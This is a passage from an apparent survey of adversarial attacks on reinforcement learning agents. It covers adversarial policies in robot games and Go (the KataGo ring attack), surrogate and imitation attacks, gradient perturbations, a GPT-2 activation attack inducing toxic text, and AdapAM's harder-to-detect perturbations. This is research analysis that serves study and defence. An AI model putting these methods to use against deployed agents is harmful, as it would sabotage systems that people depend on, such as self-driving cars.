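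StarCraft II rewards players in a similar way, and the new attack won 98% of games there, while the founding attack won 31%. The new attack also did better in the robot games, which are closer to zero-sum. In You Shall Not Pass, the victim avoided defeat in 26% of games against the new attack and 48% against the founding attack. Part of this improvement may come from the robot games not being exactly zero-sum, and part may come from the training method, since Guo and colleagues also found less variation between training runs.

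To train the attacker, Guo and colleagues fit one network to its own value function and another to the victim's, using the victim's reward at each step. They derive a lower bound on the attacker's new value after an update and an upper bound on the victim's. The difference between these bounds is a lower bound on the gap, so an update that raises it cannot make the gap smaller. In practice they replace the bounds with PPO's clipping:

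$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min(\rho_t A^\alpha_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t)A^\alpha_t) - \min(\rho_t A^\nu_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t)A^\nu_t)\big].$$

Here $A^\alpha_t$ and $A^\nu_t$ are the two players' advantages, and $\mathrm{clip}(\rho_t)$ keeps the probability ratio near 1. The guarantee does not extend to this formula. When an action hurts the victim, $A^\nu_t$ is negative and the second part grows with $\rho_t$ without bound, so the victim's part lacks the usual limit on large updates.

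In Sumo Ants, a player that falls out of the ring without touching its opponent gets a draw, and the attacker exploited this rule by jumping out. Hiding the attacker from the victim made no difference, because the attack did not depend on what the victim saw. The high rate of draws reflects a fault in the game and should not count as evidence of a weak victim.

The retraining results show that testing only against a weak attack can make a victim look more robust than it is. A StarCraft II victim retrained against the founding attack avoided defeat in 87% of games against that attack, but in only 4% against the new one. A victim retrained against the new attack avoided defeat in 89% of games against it and 99% against the founding attack.

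### Learning the victim's value function from its rewards

Gong, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Curiosity-Driven and Victim-Aware Adversarial Policies*, start from Guo and colleagues' attack and use the estimated value function for a second purpose, to decide where the attacker should explore. They assume that the victim's rewards are visible, on the grounds that information about an environment is usually public. The victim's value when it faces the attacker $\pi_\alpha$ is

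$$V^\nu_{\pi_\alpha}(s_t) = \mathbb{E}\big[r^\nu_t + \gamma V^\nu_{\pi_\alpha}(s_{t+1})\big].$$

The attacker starts with a random network for $V^\nu_{\pi_\alpha}$ and repeatedly reduces the squared difference between the two sides on the games it has played:

$$\Big(V^\nu_{\pi_\alpha}(s_t) - \big(r^\nu_t + \gamma V^\nu_{\pi_\alpha}(s_{t+1})\big)\Big)^2.$$

This is temporal-difference learning: each prediction moves toward the reward just received plus the next prediction.

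The last hidden layer of this network, $\phi(s)$, summarises the state in terms that matter for the victim's future reward. Gong and colleagues feed it to a fixed random network $g$ and to a second network $\hat g$ that learns to predict the output of $g$. The prediction error is an intrinsic bonus, extra reward for reaching unfamiliar states, much like CALM's bonus for unfamiliar words:

$$e_t = \big\|\hat g(\phi(s_t)) - g(\phi(s_t))\big\|^2.$$

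Using $\phi(s)$ as input should make the bonus favour states that are new in ways that affect the victim's prospects, whereas with raw states the attacker would also earn a bonus for new poses that make no difference to the victim. In Guo and colleagues' objective, the attacker adds the advantage computed from the $\phi(s)$ bonus, times a weight $\lambda$, to its ordinary advantage.

The table gives the attackers' win rates in percent.

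| Game | Guo and colleagues' attack | With a bonus on raw states | With a bonus on $\phi(s)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kick and Defend | 76 | 79 | 84 |
| You Shall Not Pass | 66 | 71 | 76 |
| Sumo Ants | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Sumo Humans | 43 | 44 | 46 |
| Run to Goal Ants | 3 | 10 | 27 |
| StarCraft II | 96 | 96 | 96 |

Gong and colleagues report an average gain of 7.3%, meaning percentage points, over the six games. Run to Goal Ants, a race between two four-legged robots, accounts for 24 of the 44 points gained in total. Without it, the average gain is 4 points. They also report that using $\phi(s)$ instead of raw states adds 5.8% on average, but the table gives that figure only for the five robot games. Over all six, the gain is 4.8 points. Each evaluation lasted 100 matches, so a single win rate near 75% has a standard error of about 4 points. The averages over five training runs are steadier, but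 differences of one to three points still mean little. The best evidence for the method is Run to Goal Ants, where the older attack hardly ever won.

Hiding the attacker from the victim worked less well against the new attack than against the older one. In You Shall Not Pass, a runner that could not see its opponent avoided defeat in 99% of games against the older attacker but in only 40% against the new one. Many of the new attacker's wins therefore do not depend on what the runner sees of it, and that attacker may just be better at blocking the runner.

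Gong and colleagues treat the victim's value function as unknown and train a substitute. The victim learned its value function against its training opponents, while the substitute predicts how the victim will do against the attacker. The attack still requires the victim's reward, so, like Guo and colleagues' attack, it is strictly black-box only if that reward is public.

Cai, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *VCAT*, remove even this requirement. They adapt the method to traffic, where the victim is a self-driving car and the attacker drives another car at a junction. In place of the victim's true reward they use a guess:

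$$\hat r^\nu = \lambda_1 r_{\text{target}} - \lambda_2 r_{\text{acc}} - \lambda_3 r_{\text{collision}}.$$

The attacker assumes that the victim is rewarded for reaching its destination and penalized for acceleration and collisions, and chooses the weights itself. At one of three simulated junctions, this attacker reached a high crash rate, while several standard reinforcement learning attackers failed to learn to cause crashes from the sparse reward. A plausible guess at the victim's reward can apparently give an attacker useful step-by-step feedback, at least when the victim's aims are as easy to guess as a car's.

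### Querying the victim's network in Go

The robots in these experiments were never very good at their games, so their weaknesses might disappear in stronger agents. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* by attacking KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board to surround territory and capture enemy groups. KataGo learned by self-play. Its network has a policy output, which gives a probability for each move, and a value output, which estimates the chance of winning. Before each move, KataGo searches through possible continuations, and the number of "visits" measures how much it searches.

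Wang and colleagues' attacker needed what they call gray-box access, meaning it could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see the weights. It did not need KataGo's reward, because the result of a Go game is public. The attacker also searches ahead. An ordinary search would assume that the opponent chooses moves the way the attacker does, so Wang and colleagues' search instead samples the victim's moves from KataGo's policy output. The attacker can then plan to exploit mistakes that KataGo is likely to make but a good player would not.

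Such queries are a large privilege, since an ordinary opponent sees only the moves KataGo plays, but the strict list does not mention them. Other parts of the attack go beyond the list. Wang and colleagues built the attacker on KataGo's own network design, though they note that another training system of the same type would also work. They trained the attacker's network from random weights, first against older, weaker versions of KataGo that the program's developers had published.

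The first attacker exploited a quirk of scoring by tricking KataGo into passing while the attacker still had stones in KataGo's territory, which ended the game in the attacker's favour. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, and was trained with 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the attacker lost its next 1,000 games.

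A new attacker exploits a deeper weakness by letting KataGo build a large ring of connected stones, then surrounding the ring and capturing it. It won all 1,048 games against the patched program playing without search. Training the attacker took about 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. The attacker loses to human amateurs, so it must be winning through a specific fault in KataGo.

KataGo's value output would have been a poor guide for an attacker here, because a victim's value estimate can be least reliable in the positions that an attacker wants to find. In a typical loss, KataGo's estimated chance of winning stayed above 99% for most of the game and often fell only one move before the capture. The attacker's own predictions changed much more gradually.

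The attack program transferred poorly to other Go programs, but people can use its strategy against them. Without further training, it won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. Its search still modeled the opponent as KataGo, so it often mispredicted the opponent's replies. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the strategy by studying the attacker's games. Playing without computer help, he won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won a game in which he gave the bot a nine-stone head start. Other people have used the strategy against Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and other programs. They can do so without querying KataGo's network, although finding the weakness took millions of queries.

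KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its self-play games from positions with such rings. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) attacked later versions of this defence and tried two others. One alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and retraining the victim. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from neighbouring points layer by layer, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The attackers had the same gray-box access as before. The table combines both papers' results.

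| Victim | Attack | Victim's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original KataGo | Ring | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| Original KataGo | Ring | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo trained on ring positions, May 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 47% |
| The same defence, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same defence, December 2023 | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| The same defence, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
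| After nine rounds of retraining | Ring, from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds of retraining | Ring, newly trained | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds of retraining | Ring, newly trained | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones, expecting to recapture, but a rule against repeating board positions blocks the recapture.

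Each defence worked against the attackers it was trained against. The May 2023 version won nearly all its games against the original ring attack, until Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further. The victim retrained over nine rounds beat every earlier attacker, but a new one learned to beat it at 512 visits with less than 5% of the victim's training compute. That attacker's win rate fell to 4% at 4,096 visits, which suggests that the defence made the victim harder to beat when it searched more. The transformer result rules out the convolutional design as the sole cause of the weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program that plays only copies of itself is unlikely to explore positions that both copies misjudge.

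The attacker's search was important in these games. Without it, the newly trained ring attacker won only 13% of games against the retrained victim. But a human expert also reproduced attacks on the defended programs, so a player without access to the network could still exploit the weakness.

### Reading values and activations during play

In *Red Teaming with Mind Reading*, Casper, Killian and colleagues (2022) give the attacker the state and some of the victim network's internal outputs at each step, as the victim computes them. This attacker needs access to the network in every game it plays, whereas SA-RL's attacker needs the victim's reward only during training.

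Casper and colleagues trained four kinds of attacker in Google Research Football, where each agent controls a team of 11 players. The 20 victims had each trained for 50 million steps, and the attackers then trained against them for another 50 million. The first kind, a black-box control, observed only the game. The second also observed the victim's value estimate and its probabilities for the next action, the third observed the game and the activations of the victim's last hidden layer, and the fourth observed all of these. The action probabilities help the attacker predict what the victim will do next. The value estimate helps the attacker learn its own, which should be roughly the negative of the victim's.

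All three informed attackers ended up stronger than the control, but the one that saw only values and action probabilities had a smaller advantage. The two that saw activations did as well after 5 million training steps as the control did after 50 million. The victim's policy and value outputs are both computed from the activations, so the activations contain all the information in those outputs and more. Every attacker trained on the same kind of reward, including points for moving the ball forward, so the tenfold reduction in training steps comes from access to the victim's internal outputs and not from a denser reward.

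The advantage was smaller in a test on GPT-2, a small language model, where the attacker altered the activations in one layer to make the model write toxic text. Attackers that could also read the activations learned faster, but the control attackers, which could not, had caught up after 150,000 steps. The control is "black-box" only in a narrow sense, because it too could write into the model's activations. In a third experiment, Casper and colleagues trained a simulated robot against an attacker to make the robot more robust, and letting the attacker read the robot's internal state brought no clear benefit.

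Casper and colleagues see this kind of access as an advantage for defenders, since developers can look inside their own models and most attackers cannot. They conclude that auditors who can only query a model may miss weaknesses they would find with full access. The football results support this when the number of test games is limited. With unlimited games, the black-box attacker also improves, but it did not catch up in this experiment.

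### Following the victim's critic

Recent attacks with full access to the network often target the critic, because it estimates long-term consequences that the next reward leaves out. *CIVA* (2026) attacks DreamerV3, an agent that learns a model of its world and keeps a memory of past images across steps. This memory makes the agent hard to disturb with a single altered image, so the attack searches for changes that keep pushing in a harmful direction.

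The attacker first works offline, following the critic's gradient for eight steps on each of 600 images to find a small change that lowers the victim's predicted return. Each image has 12,288 pixel values, but the changes have a lot in common, so singular value decomposition, a standard way to find the main patterns in data, can reduce them to 32 directions. During play, the attacker only chooses how much of each direction to add and smooths its choices over time.

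In a walking task, this lowered the victim's average reward by 26.07%, from 952 to 704. In the Atari game Pong, the victim's score fell by 85.71%, from 21 to 3. But with a score of 3 the victim still won more points than it lost, so the attack might well count as a failure under a surrogate reward based only on who wins.

The paper's ablations, each of which changes part of the attack, were run on the walking task:

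| Version of the attack | Drop in reward |
|---|---|
| Full attack | 26.07% |
| Without smoothing | 26.84% |
| Critic's gradient, searching all pixels | 12.61% |
| Critic's gradient, 32 random directions | 6.90% |
| Predicted next reward in place of the critic | 4.84% |

The last row supports using values rather than rewards, because changes that lower the next predicted reward do not necessarily hurt the victim later. The critic's gradient alone was not enough either, which is consistent with the weak critic attack in Zhang and colleagues' robot experiments. Each version was tested for five episodes, so small differences, such as the one made by smoothing, are uncertain.

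In a broader comparison with similar results, *ARB4WM* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks on four Dreamer-type agents across 20 simulated control tasks, again with full access. Attacks on the agent's value estimate or its internal picture of the world could do as much damage as attacks aimed directly at its actions. Perturbations early in an episode were especially harmful. Simple defences such as compressing or smoothing the images helped little once the attacker took them into account.

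Developers can also use the critic to build an attacker for training. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) starts from the agent's action-value function $Q^\pi(s,a)$, which estimates the return after action $a$ in state $s$. If an attacker shows the agent a false state $\tilde s$, the agent chooses its action for $\tilde s$, but the consequences follow from the true state. The value of the false state to the attacker is therefore

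$$Q^\nu(s,\tilde s) = \mathbb{E}_{\tilde a\sim\pi(\cdot\mid\tilde s)}\big[-Q^\pi(s,\tilde a)\big].$$

In this formula, $\nu$ stands for the attacker. The developer can derive the attacker's preferences from the agent's own critic instead of learning a separate value function for the attacker, but the attacker then shares the critic's mistakes. If the critic rated a losing position as safe, as KataGo's did with its rings of stones, it would steer the attacker away from the weakness the attacker should find.

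## Attacks that train a surrogate victim

A surrogate victim is a model that an attacker trains to stand in for the real victim. It provides gradients, which show how a small change to the input would change the action, and predictions of what the victim would do in situations that have not come up yet. The attacker cannot get either from the real victim. Guo and colleagues' attacker learns a value network that is a partial surrogate, since it predicts the victim's future reward but not its actions.

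Gradients are most useful to an attacker who perturbs observations. A common way to use them is the fast gradient sign method. Let $\hat\pi$ be the surrogate's policy and $a^*$ the action it prefers in state $s$. The method changes every number in the input by $\varepsilon$, up or down, in whichever direction makes $a^*$ less likely:

$$\delta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(-\nabla_s \log \hat\pi(a^*\mid s)\big).$$

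The attacker then adds $\delta$ to the real victim's input. This works only if a change that misleads the surrogate also misleads the victim, a property called *transferability*. Researchers first saw it in image classifiers, where a picture altered to fool one network often fools others trained for the same task.

### Retraining and imitation

An attacker can get a surrogate by training a new agent on the victim's task. This requires no records of the victim's play, but it does require the training environment and a reward, which a strict attacker has to write itself. Retraining assumes that two agents trained on the same task come to rely on the same input features, such as the position of the ball in Pong, even if they started from different random weights.

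The attacker can also record what the victim observes and does, and train a network to reproduce it. Given recorded pairs $(o_i, a_i)$, it looks for the parameters $\theta$ that minimise

$$\sum_i \ell\big(\hat\pi_\theta(o_i),\, a_i\big),$$

where $\ell$ measures how far the surrogate's output is from the recorded action. Imitation needs neither the environment nor the reward, and it fits the strict definition. It assumes that the attacker can see the victim's observations in a usable form, and that the recordings cover the states in which the attack will take place.

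*Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Pan et al., 2019) compared the two approaches on TORCS, a driving simulator. Perturbations computed on an imitator did more damage than those computed on a retrained agent, whether or not the surrogate had the victim's architecture. But the imitator learned from unusually good data, the victim's estimated value for every possible action, which shows how close the victim came to choosing a different one. Under the strict definition, the attacker cannot see those estimates.

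Xiao and colleagues also did better than the retrained agents with an attack that needs no surrogate. It changes one pixel at a time and measures how the victim's output responds, which takes 14,112 queries for an image of 84 by 84 pixels. They cut this to between about 1,200 and 6,000 queries, with similar damage, by concentrating on the pixels that mattered most. The victim has to answer queries about altered images, so an attacker with only recordings could not use this method.

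### Early transfer tests

In 2017, *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* tested white-box attacks and also whether attacks transfer between reinforcement learning agents. The team trained agents on four Atari games with three learning algorithms and kept up to three of the best agents for each combination of game and algorithm. They then computed perturbations on one agent and applied them to another.

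In the easier setting, the attacker knew the victim's training algorithm, hyperparameters and architecture, and lacked only its random starting weights. In the harder setting, the attacker trained the surrogate with a different algorithm from the victim's. Both attackers had access to the training environment, so neither would count as strict. White-box perturbations did the most damage, followed by those from a surrogate trained with the victim's algorithm, then those from a surrogate trained with a different one. Even these lowered the victim's score substantially in most games, especially when the perturbations were larger.

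Transfer was strongest when the attacker made large changes to a few pixels instead of tiny changes to all of them. When transferred across algorithms, these perturbations were nearly as effective as white-box ones for most combinations of game and algorithm. In one Pong example, the best such change drew a fake ball below the real one. One explanation, which the paper does not test, is that a fake ball would probably mislead any agent that tracks the ball, whereas the effect of a faint pattern over the whole screen depends more on the details of one network.

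### Surrogates from intercepted signals

*Snooping Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Inkawhich, Chen and Li, 2019) assumes that the attacker has no access to the training environment. Its example is a vehicle that sends camera images to a server over a wireless network and receives its actions through a separate channel. The attacker can always see and alter the images, but may be able to intercept only some of the other signals, for instance because of encryption. It trains whatever surrogate the signals it can intercept allow.

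| Signals intercepted besides the images | What the surrogate learns to predict |
|---|---|
| None | The next image |
| Rewards | The victim's future reward |
| Actions | The victim's next action |
| Rewards and actions | Any of these, and when an attack would do most harm |

Attackers who intercept the rewards fall outside the strict definition, because these are the rewards the victim trained on. The other two fit it.

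Inkawhich and colleagues attacked agents trained with deep Q-learning and PPO on four Atari games. For comparison, they let one attacker use the environment to retrain a copy of the victim. Attacks using surrogates that predicted actions did about as much damage as attacks using the retrained copies in all four games. Surrogates that predicted future reward generally required larger perturbations to do the same damage.

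The image predictors were usually the weakest, but in Breakout they roughly matched the others. Inkawhich and colleagues suggest that this is because the current image and the victim's move fully determine the next image in Breakout, so a network that predicts the image has to learn how the victim moves its paddle. This surrogate does not choose actions, so it cannot share the victim's decision boundaries. Transfer seems to need only that both networks rely on similar parts of the image, in which case an attacker could harm an agent without knowing the agent's goal.

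Computing each perturbation over several steps worked no better than the one-step method, although extra steps normally make a perturbation more effective against the network that supplies the gradients. The extra steps probably fitted the perturbation to quirks of the surrogate that the victim did not share.

With both actions and rewards, the attacker could also save its perturbations for important moments. It predicted the next image for each possible action and estimated the future reward from each of those images. If $q$ is the list of estimates, the attacker struck only when

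$$\max\big(\mathrm{softmax}(q)\big) - \min\big(\mathrm{softmax}(q)\big) \ge \beta,$$

that is, when the choice of action seemed to make a big difference. Softmax turns the estimates into positive numbers that add up to 1, and $\beta$ is a threshold that the attacker picks. This did much more damage than striking at random times, but less than timing based on a retrained agent. A retrained agent has tried bad actions and seen what follows. The recordings contain only the choices of one competent player.

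### Where imitation breaks down

The same gap in the recordings can undermine the perturbations themselves. Let $e(s)$ be the probability that the surrogate and the victim disagree in state $s$. The attacker can measure the average disagreement over ordinary play, but the attack depends on the average over the states that the attack produces:

$$E_{\text{recorded}} = \sum_s d_0(s)\,e(s), \qquad E_{\text{attack}} = \sum_s d_\alpha(s)\,e(s).$$

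$d_0$ and $d_\alpha$ describe how often play visits each state without and with the attack, respectively. Suppose the victim is a robot that spends 0.1% of its ordinary time off balance, and the surrogate wrongly predicts half of its actions in those states. This adds 0.05 percentage points to the recorded error. If an attack keeps the robot off balance 40% of the time, the same mistakes add 20 points. A successful attack drives the victim into states it normally avoids, so the surrogate tends to become less accurate as the attack begins to work.

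Zhao, Shumailov and colleagues (2019), in *Blackbox Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents Using Approximated Temporal Information*, probably ran into this problem. Their attacker had no training environment and knew nothing about how the victim had learned. It recorded 500 episodes of a game and trained a network to predict the victim's next one or ten actions from recent observations and actions. The games were Pong, Space Invaders and Cartpole, in which the player balances a pole on a moving cart. On recordings held back from training, the predictions were 82% to 97% accurate, averaging about 90%.

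The surrogate's accurate predictions did not produce strong attacks. Zhao and colleagues compared perturbations based on the surrogate's gradients with random noise of the same size. In Cartpole, the gradient-based perturbations changed the victim's action more often than noise did, but in all three games they lowered the score only about as much. A single wrong move often does little harm because the victim has time to correct it.

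The attacks also weakened as they went on. Zhao and colleagues hypothesize that the surrogate had seen only the actions the victim prefers and could not predict how the victim would recover from a mistake. This fits the argument about unfamiliar states, though they did not measure the surrogate's accuracy separately in those states.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that every attack of this kind should be compared with random noise as a baseline. In the same year, Inkawhich and colleagues had also noticed that small amounts of noise badly hurt Atari agents, so they trained their victims with noise first. The attacks still worked. The two results are compatible, because a surrogate adds little when any disturbance makes an agent fail, but the direction of the perturbation matters when the agent tolerates noise. Inkawhich and colleagues also appear to have recorded much more play than Zhao and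 colleagues.

Zhao and colleagues also used predictions ten steps ahead for what they call a time-bomb attack. The attacker perturbs a single observation to change an action several steps later, leaving the observations in between alone. Using a surrogate trained on a deep Q-learning agent, the attacker could do this to agents that had learned the same game with two other algorithms. The success rate passed 70% for every agent and game with perturbations above 0.7, on a scale where pixel brightness runs from 0 to 1, but changes that large are easy to see. The attack is also less precise than its name suggests, since one altered move changes the course of the game, and later actions may change for that reason alone.

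The amount of recorded play matters too. Behzadan and Hsu (2019), in *Adversarial Exploitation of Policy Imitation*, imitated three Cartpole agents from 5,000, 2,500 or 1,000 recorded steps. Their attacker had an easier task than Zhao and colleagues', because it saw the victim's rewards and could train the surrogate in a replica of the environment. The table shows how many of the victim's actions the perturbations changed in a 500-step episode.

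| Recorded steps | Deep Q-learning victim | A2C victim | PPO victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 175 | 156 | 174 |
| 2,500 | 78 | 151 | 113 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 22 | 75 |

A2C, like PPO, trains a policy and a value function together. A thousand steps is only two full-length episodes, and that many were almost useless for the deep Q-learning victim.

In a separate test, Behzadan and Hsu used each surrogate's value estimates to choose the action that would hurt the victim most, and trained a second agent to decide when to attack. They assumed that every perturbation would produce the action the attacker wanted. Even with only 1,000 recorded steps, the attacker needed just 6 to 11 perturbations per episode to lower each victim's score by more than 475 points on average. A rough copy of the victim was apparently good enough for choosing a harmful action, but much less reliable for finding a perturbation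 that changes the victim's action.

### Predicting how the runner will react

Wu and colleagues' attacker controls only the opponent, so it cannot add a gradient-based perturbation directly to the victim's input. But it can move the opponent's body, which changes the part of the input that describes that body. Wu and colleagues look for small changes in the opponent's behaviour that cause large changes in the victim's. A well-trained victim usually picks a good action, so making it choose a very different one should usually hurt it.

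The attack needs two predictions, and trains a network for each. The imitated policy $F$ takes the victim's observation $o_t$ and predicts its action $a^\nu_t$. The transition model $H$ takes the observation and both players' actions and predicts what the victim will observe next. In You Shall Not Pass, the observation has 380 numbers and each action has 17. The attacker trains $F$ by minimising

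$$\Big\| \max\big(|F(o_t) - a^\nu_t| - \kappa,\ 0\big) \Big\|_2^2,$$

and trains $H$ with a loss of the same form. Errors below the tolerance $\kappa$ cost nothing, so training concentrates on the largest ones. The imitated policy has two hidden layers of 64 units, whereas the runner's own network has two of 128, so the attacker does not need to copy the architecture.

Now take a step from a recorded game. The attacker made the move $a^\alpha_t$, after which the victim observed $o_{t+1}$ and responded with $a^\nu_{t+1}$. The attacker's updated policy would make a slightly different move, $\tilde a^\alpha_t$. The two networks predict what would follow:

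$$\tilde o_{t+1} = H(o_t, a^\nu_t, \tilde a^\alpha_t), \qquad \tilde a^\nu_{t+1} = F(\tilde o_{t+1}).$$

The *action deviation* compares this prediction with what really happened:

$$L_{\text{dev}} = \big\|\tilde a^\nu_{t+1} - a^\nu_{t+1}\big\|_1 - \big\|\tilde o_{t+1} - o_{t+1}\big\|_1.$$

Each pair of bars denotes the sum of the absolute differences. With invented numbers, a twitch of the blocker's arm that changes the runner's observation by 0.2 and its commands by 1.5 scores 1.3, while a lunge that changes both by 3 scores 0. The change in observation is subtracted because a large change in what the runner sees would naturally change what it does.

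The runner does not depend on the blocker equally at every moment, so the attack gives each step its own weight. It computes the gradient of $F$ with respect to each of the 380 inputs and adds up the results over the 17 outputs, which gives an importance score $g_t$ for each input. A mask $M$ keeps only the inputs that describe the opponent. The attacker then checks how well these inputs alone, scaled by their importance, reproduce the predicted action:

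$$I_t = \big\|F(o_t) - F(o_t \odot g_t \odot M)\big\|_\infty, \qquad \lambda_t = \frac{1}{1+I_t}.$$

The symbol $\odot$ multiplies two lists item by item, and $I_t$ is the largest difference in any one command. If the opponent's features are enough to reproduce the action, $I_t$ is small and the weight $\lambda_t$ is close to 1, but the weight is lower if the runner is mainly reacting to something else. The attacker rescales the weights to lie between 0 and 1, then maximises the usual PPO objective plus $\lambda_t L_{\text{dev}}$, so it is still training to win.

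In each round, the attacker plays a batch of games against the real victim, updates $F$ and $H$ on those games, computes the weights and then updates its own policy. This largely avoids the problem of unfamiliar states, because the surrogate keeps learning from games against the current attacker, which include positions that ordinary recordings would miss. To test whether the remaining imitation error mattered, Wu and colleagues replaced $F$ with the victim's actual policy. The attacker won about as often as before in both of their games, so imitation error was not limiting its success.

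They compared the method with the original attack by Gleave and colleagues on two games, You Shall Not Pass and a simulated version of Pong, and averaged the results over eight training runs.

| Measure | Founding attack | Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate, You Shall Not Pass | 50% | 60% |
| Win rate, Pong | 90% | 100% |
| Training to reach a 50% win rate, You Shall Not Pass | 20 million steps | 11 million steps |
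| Training to reach a 50% win rate, Pong | 1.3 million steps | 1.0 million steps |

The results also varied less from one training run to the next.

The weighting seems to matter more than the deviation term alone. With a constant weight, the attack won about 50% of games in You Shall Not Pass, no better than the founding attack. But the constants were between 0.01 and 0.08, while the changing weight can go up to 1, so the constant version may have been too weak. In a fairer test, random importance scores gave a win rate of about 40%, while three ways of computing importance from gradients all gave about 60%. With ordinary Euclidean distance, the attack did worse than the founding attack in You Shall Not Pass, but the choice of distance made no difference in Pong, where the observation has only 13 numbers.

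Zheng and colleagues consider the benefit of this extra training marginal. That is reasonable for the final win rate, because the ten-point gain is smaller than the spread between different teams' measurements of the original attack in You Shall Not Pass, which range from about 50% on average to 86% for the best of five runs. The saving in games is harder to dismiss, because reaching a 50% win rate with 45% fewer steps would matter to anyone who has to pay for each game or avoid notice. The strict definition puts no limit on interactions, so this saving counts for little in a comparison under that definition.

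Victims retrained against the new attack beat the adversary in more than 95% of games but, as in earlier work, played poorly against ordinary opponents. The runner won only 16% of games against an ordinary blocker, and the Pong player won 41% against an ordinary opponent. Wu and colleagues suspect that mixing ordinary opponents into the retraining would help, as it partly did for Gleave and colleagues.

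### Imitating a whole team

AdapAM (Chen et al., AAAI 2026) is a later surrogate-based attack on cooperating agents. Attacking every member of a team is easy to notice, so AdapAM perturbs only one agent's observation at a time. At each step, one network reads the state of the whole environment and picks an agent, and a second picks a harmful action for that agent. The attacker then uses surrogates to find a small perturbation that makes the agent take this action.

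It trains one surrogate per agent by *adversarial imitation*. A second network, the discriminator, sees pairs of observations and actions and learns to tell the real agent's from the surrogate's. The surrogate learns to fool it. Once the surrogate is a good enough copy, the attacker looks for the false observation $\tilde o$ that minimises

$$\|o - \tilde o\| + \max\Big(\max_{a\neq\tilde a} Z(a\mid\tilde o) - Z(\tilde a\mid\tilde o),\ 0\Big),$$

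where $\tilde a$ is the harmful action and $Z$ is the score that the surrogate gives each action. The first term keeps the change small. The second falls to zero once the surrogate prefers $\tilde a$, and the attacker relies on the real agent to do the same.

Chen and colleagues tested AdapAM on StarCraft combat maps, football scenarios and navigation tasks, perturbing an observation at every step. The table gives the victim team's win rate where the game has a winner. The comparison attacks either add random noise to every agent's observation or always perturb the same agent.

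| Game | No attack | AdapAM | Noise on all agents | One fixed agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft, 1c3s5z | 100% | 0% | 0% | 25% |
| StarCraft, 8m | 100% | 0% | 6% | 32% |
| StarCraft, bane_vs_bane | 100% | 22% | 16% | 43% |
| StarCraft, 27m_vs_30m | 94% | 28% | 23% | 47% |
| Football, counterattack | 100% | 0% | 0% | 6% |
| Football, 3 against 1 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 21% |

AdapAM did much better than the attack on a fixed agent, which suggests that it matters which agent is attacked and when. But random noise did more damage than AdapAM on the two StarCraft maps with the largest teams. Noise also did more damage on these maps against teams trained to resist perturbations, by three and four points, although Chen and colleagues write that AdapAM was the strongest attack against such teams in all cases.

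Noise had the advantage of reaching every agent, and its largest changes on these maps were about twice the size of AdapAM's. But it was easier to detect. A detector of abnormal actions scored between 0.82 and 0.92 against noise and between 0.36 and 0.71 against AdapAM, where 1 is perfect detection. The surrogates therefore seem to make an attack harder to detect rather than more destructive, although the comparison does not separate their effect from that of choosing a single agent to attack.

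The "strict black-box" label that Chen and colleagues use does not fit the attacker's training well, because that training relies on the team's reward and allows direct control of an agent's actions. They describe such control as a strong assumption in other attacks.

AdapAM may not need that control, because in the published training algorithm the attacker perturbs an observation and lets the agent choose its own action, as in the finished attack. The team's reward is a bigger obstacle to meeting the strict definition, because the networks that pick the agent and the action learn from it at every step. In games with a winner, the attacker could use the final result instead, which would bring AdapAM close to the strict definition. The feedback would then be sparse, and Chen and colleagues do not report how well AdapAM would perform with it.

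### Data, computing and error

Estimates of how much recorded play a surrogate needs vary widely. Behzadan and Hsu needed thousands of steps for Cartpole, one of the simplest tasks in the field. Inkawhich and colleagues trained on batches of 64 examples for 2.5 million iterations, refilling a store of 100,000 examples after every 30 passes through it. If each iteration is one batch, the surrogate learned from roughly 5 million recorded steps. Wu and colleagues needed no separate recordings because they reused the games the attacker had to play anyway.

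Recordings of a victim can still be easier to obtain than games against it. *Efficient and Insidious Adversaries in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Casper, 2021) gives the example of a self-driving car, for which footage of ordinary driving may be plentiful but chances to test an attack are few. Casper's method trains an imitation of the victim from recordings, trains an adversarial policy against the imitation, and then, if possible, trains that policy briefly against the real victim. The final stage is useful because an adversary trained only against an imitation may learn to exploit a fault that the real victim does not have. The attacker still needs a simulator in which to play the imitation, and Casper assumes that the attacker knows the victim's reward. Casper tried the method in simulated football and describes the findings as preliminary.

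These attacks need computing power both for training and during the attack itself. To choose how many past steps their network should see, Zhao and colleagues trained about 50 trial versions for five rounds each, which added about half as much computing again to the 500 rounds used to train the chosen version. During play, the careful perturbation method in AdapAM has to solve a small optimisation problem at every step. Xiao and colleagues class that method as too slow for real-time use on their tasks, and Zhao and colleagues left it out because a single game can contain thousands of decisions. A simulator can pause while the attacker computes, so the delay matters more for attacks on physical systems such as moving cars. Attacks in StarCraft should need less computing because the agents observe short lists of numbers instead of images.

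Behzadan and Hsu suggest that a developer might make the victim harder to copy by having it choose at random among actions that it considers almost equally good. They did not test the idea, and the victim would lose some reward.

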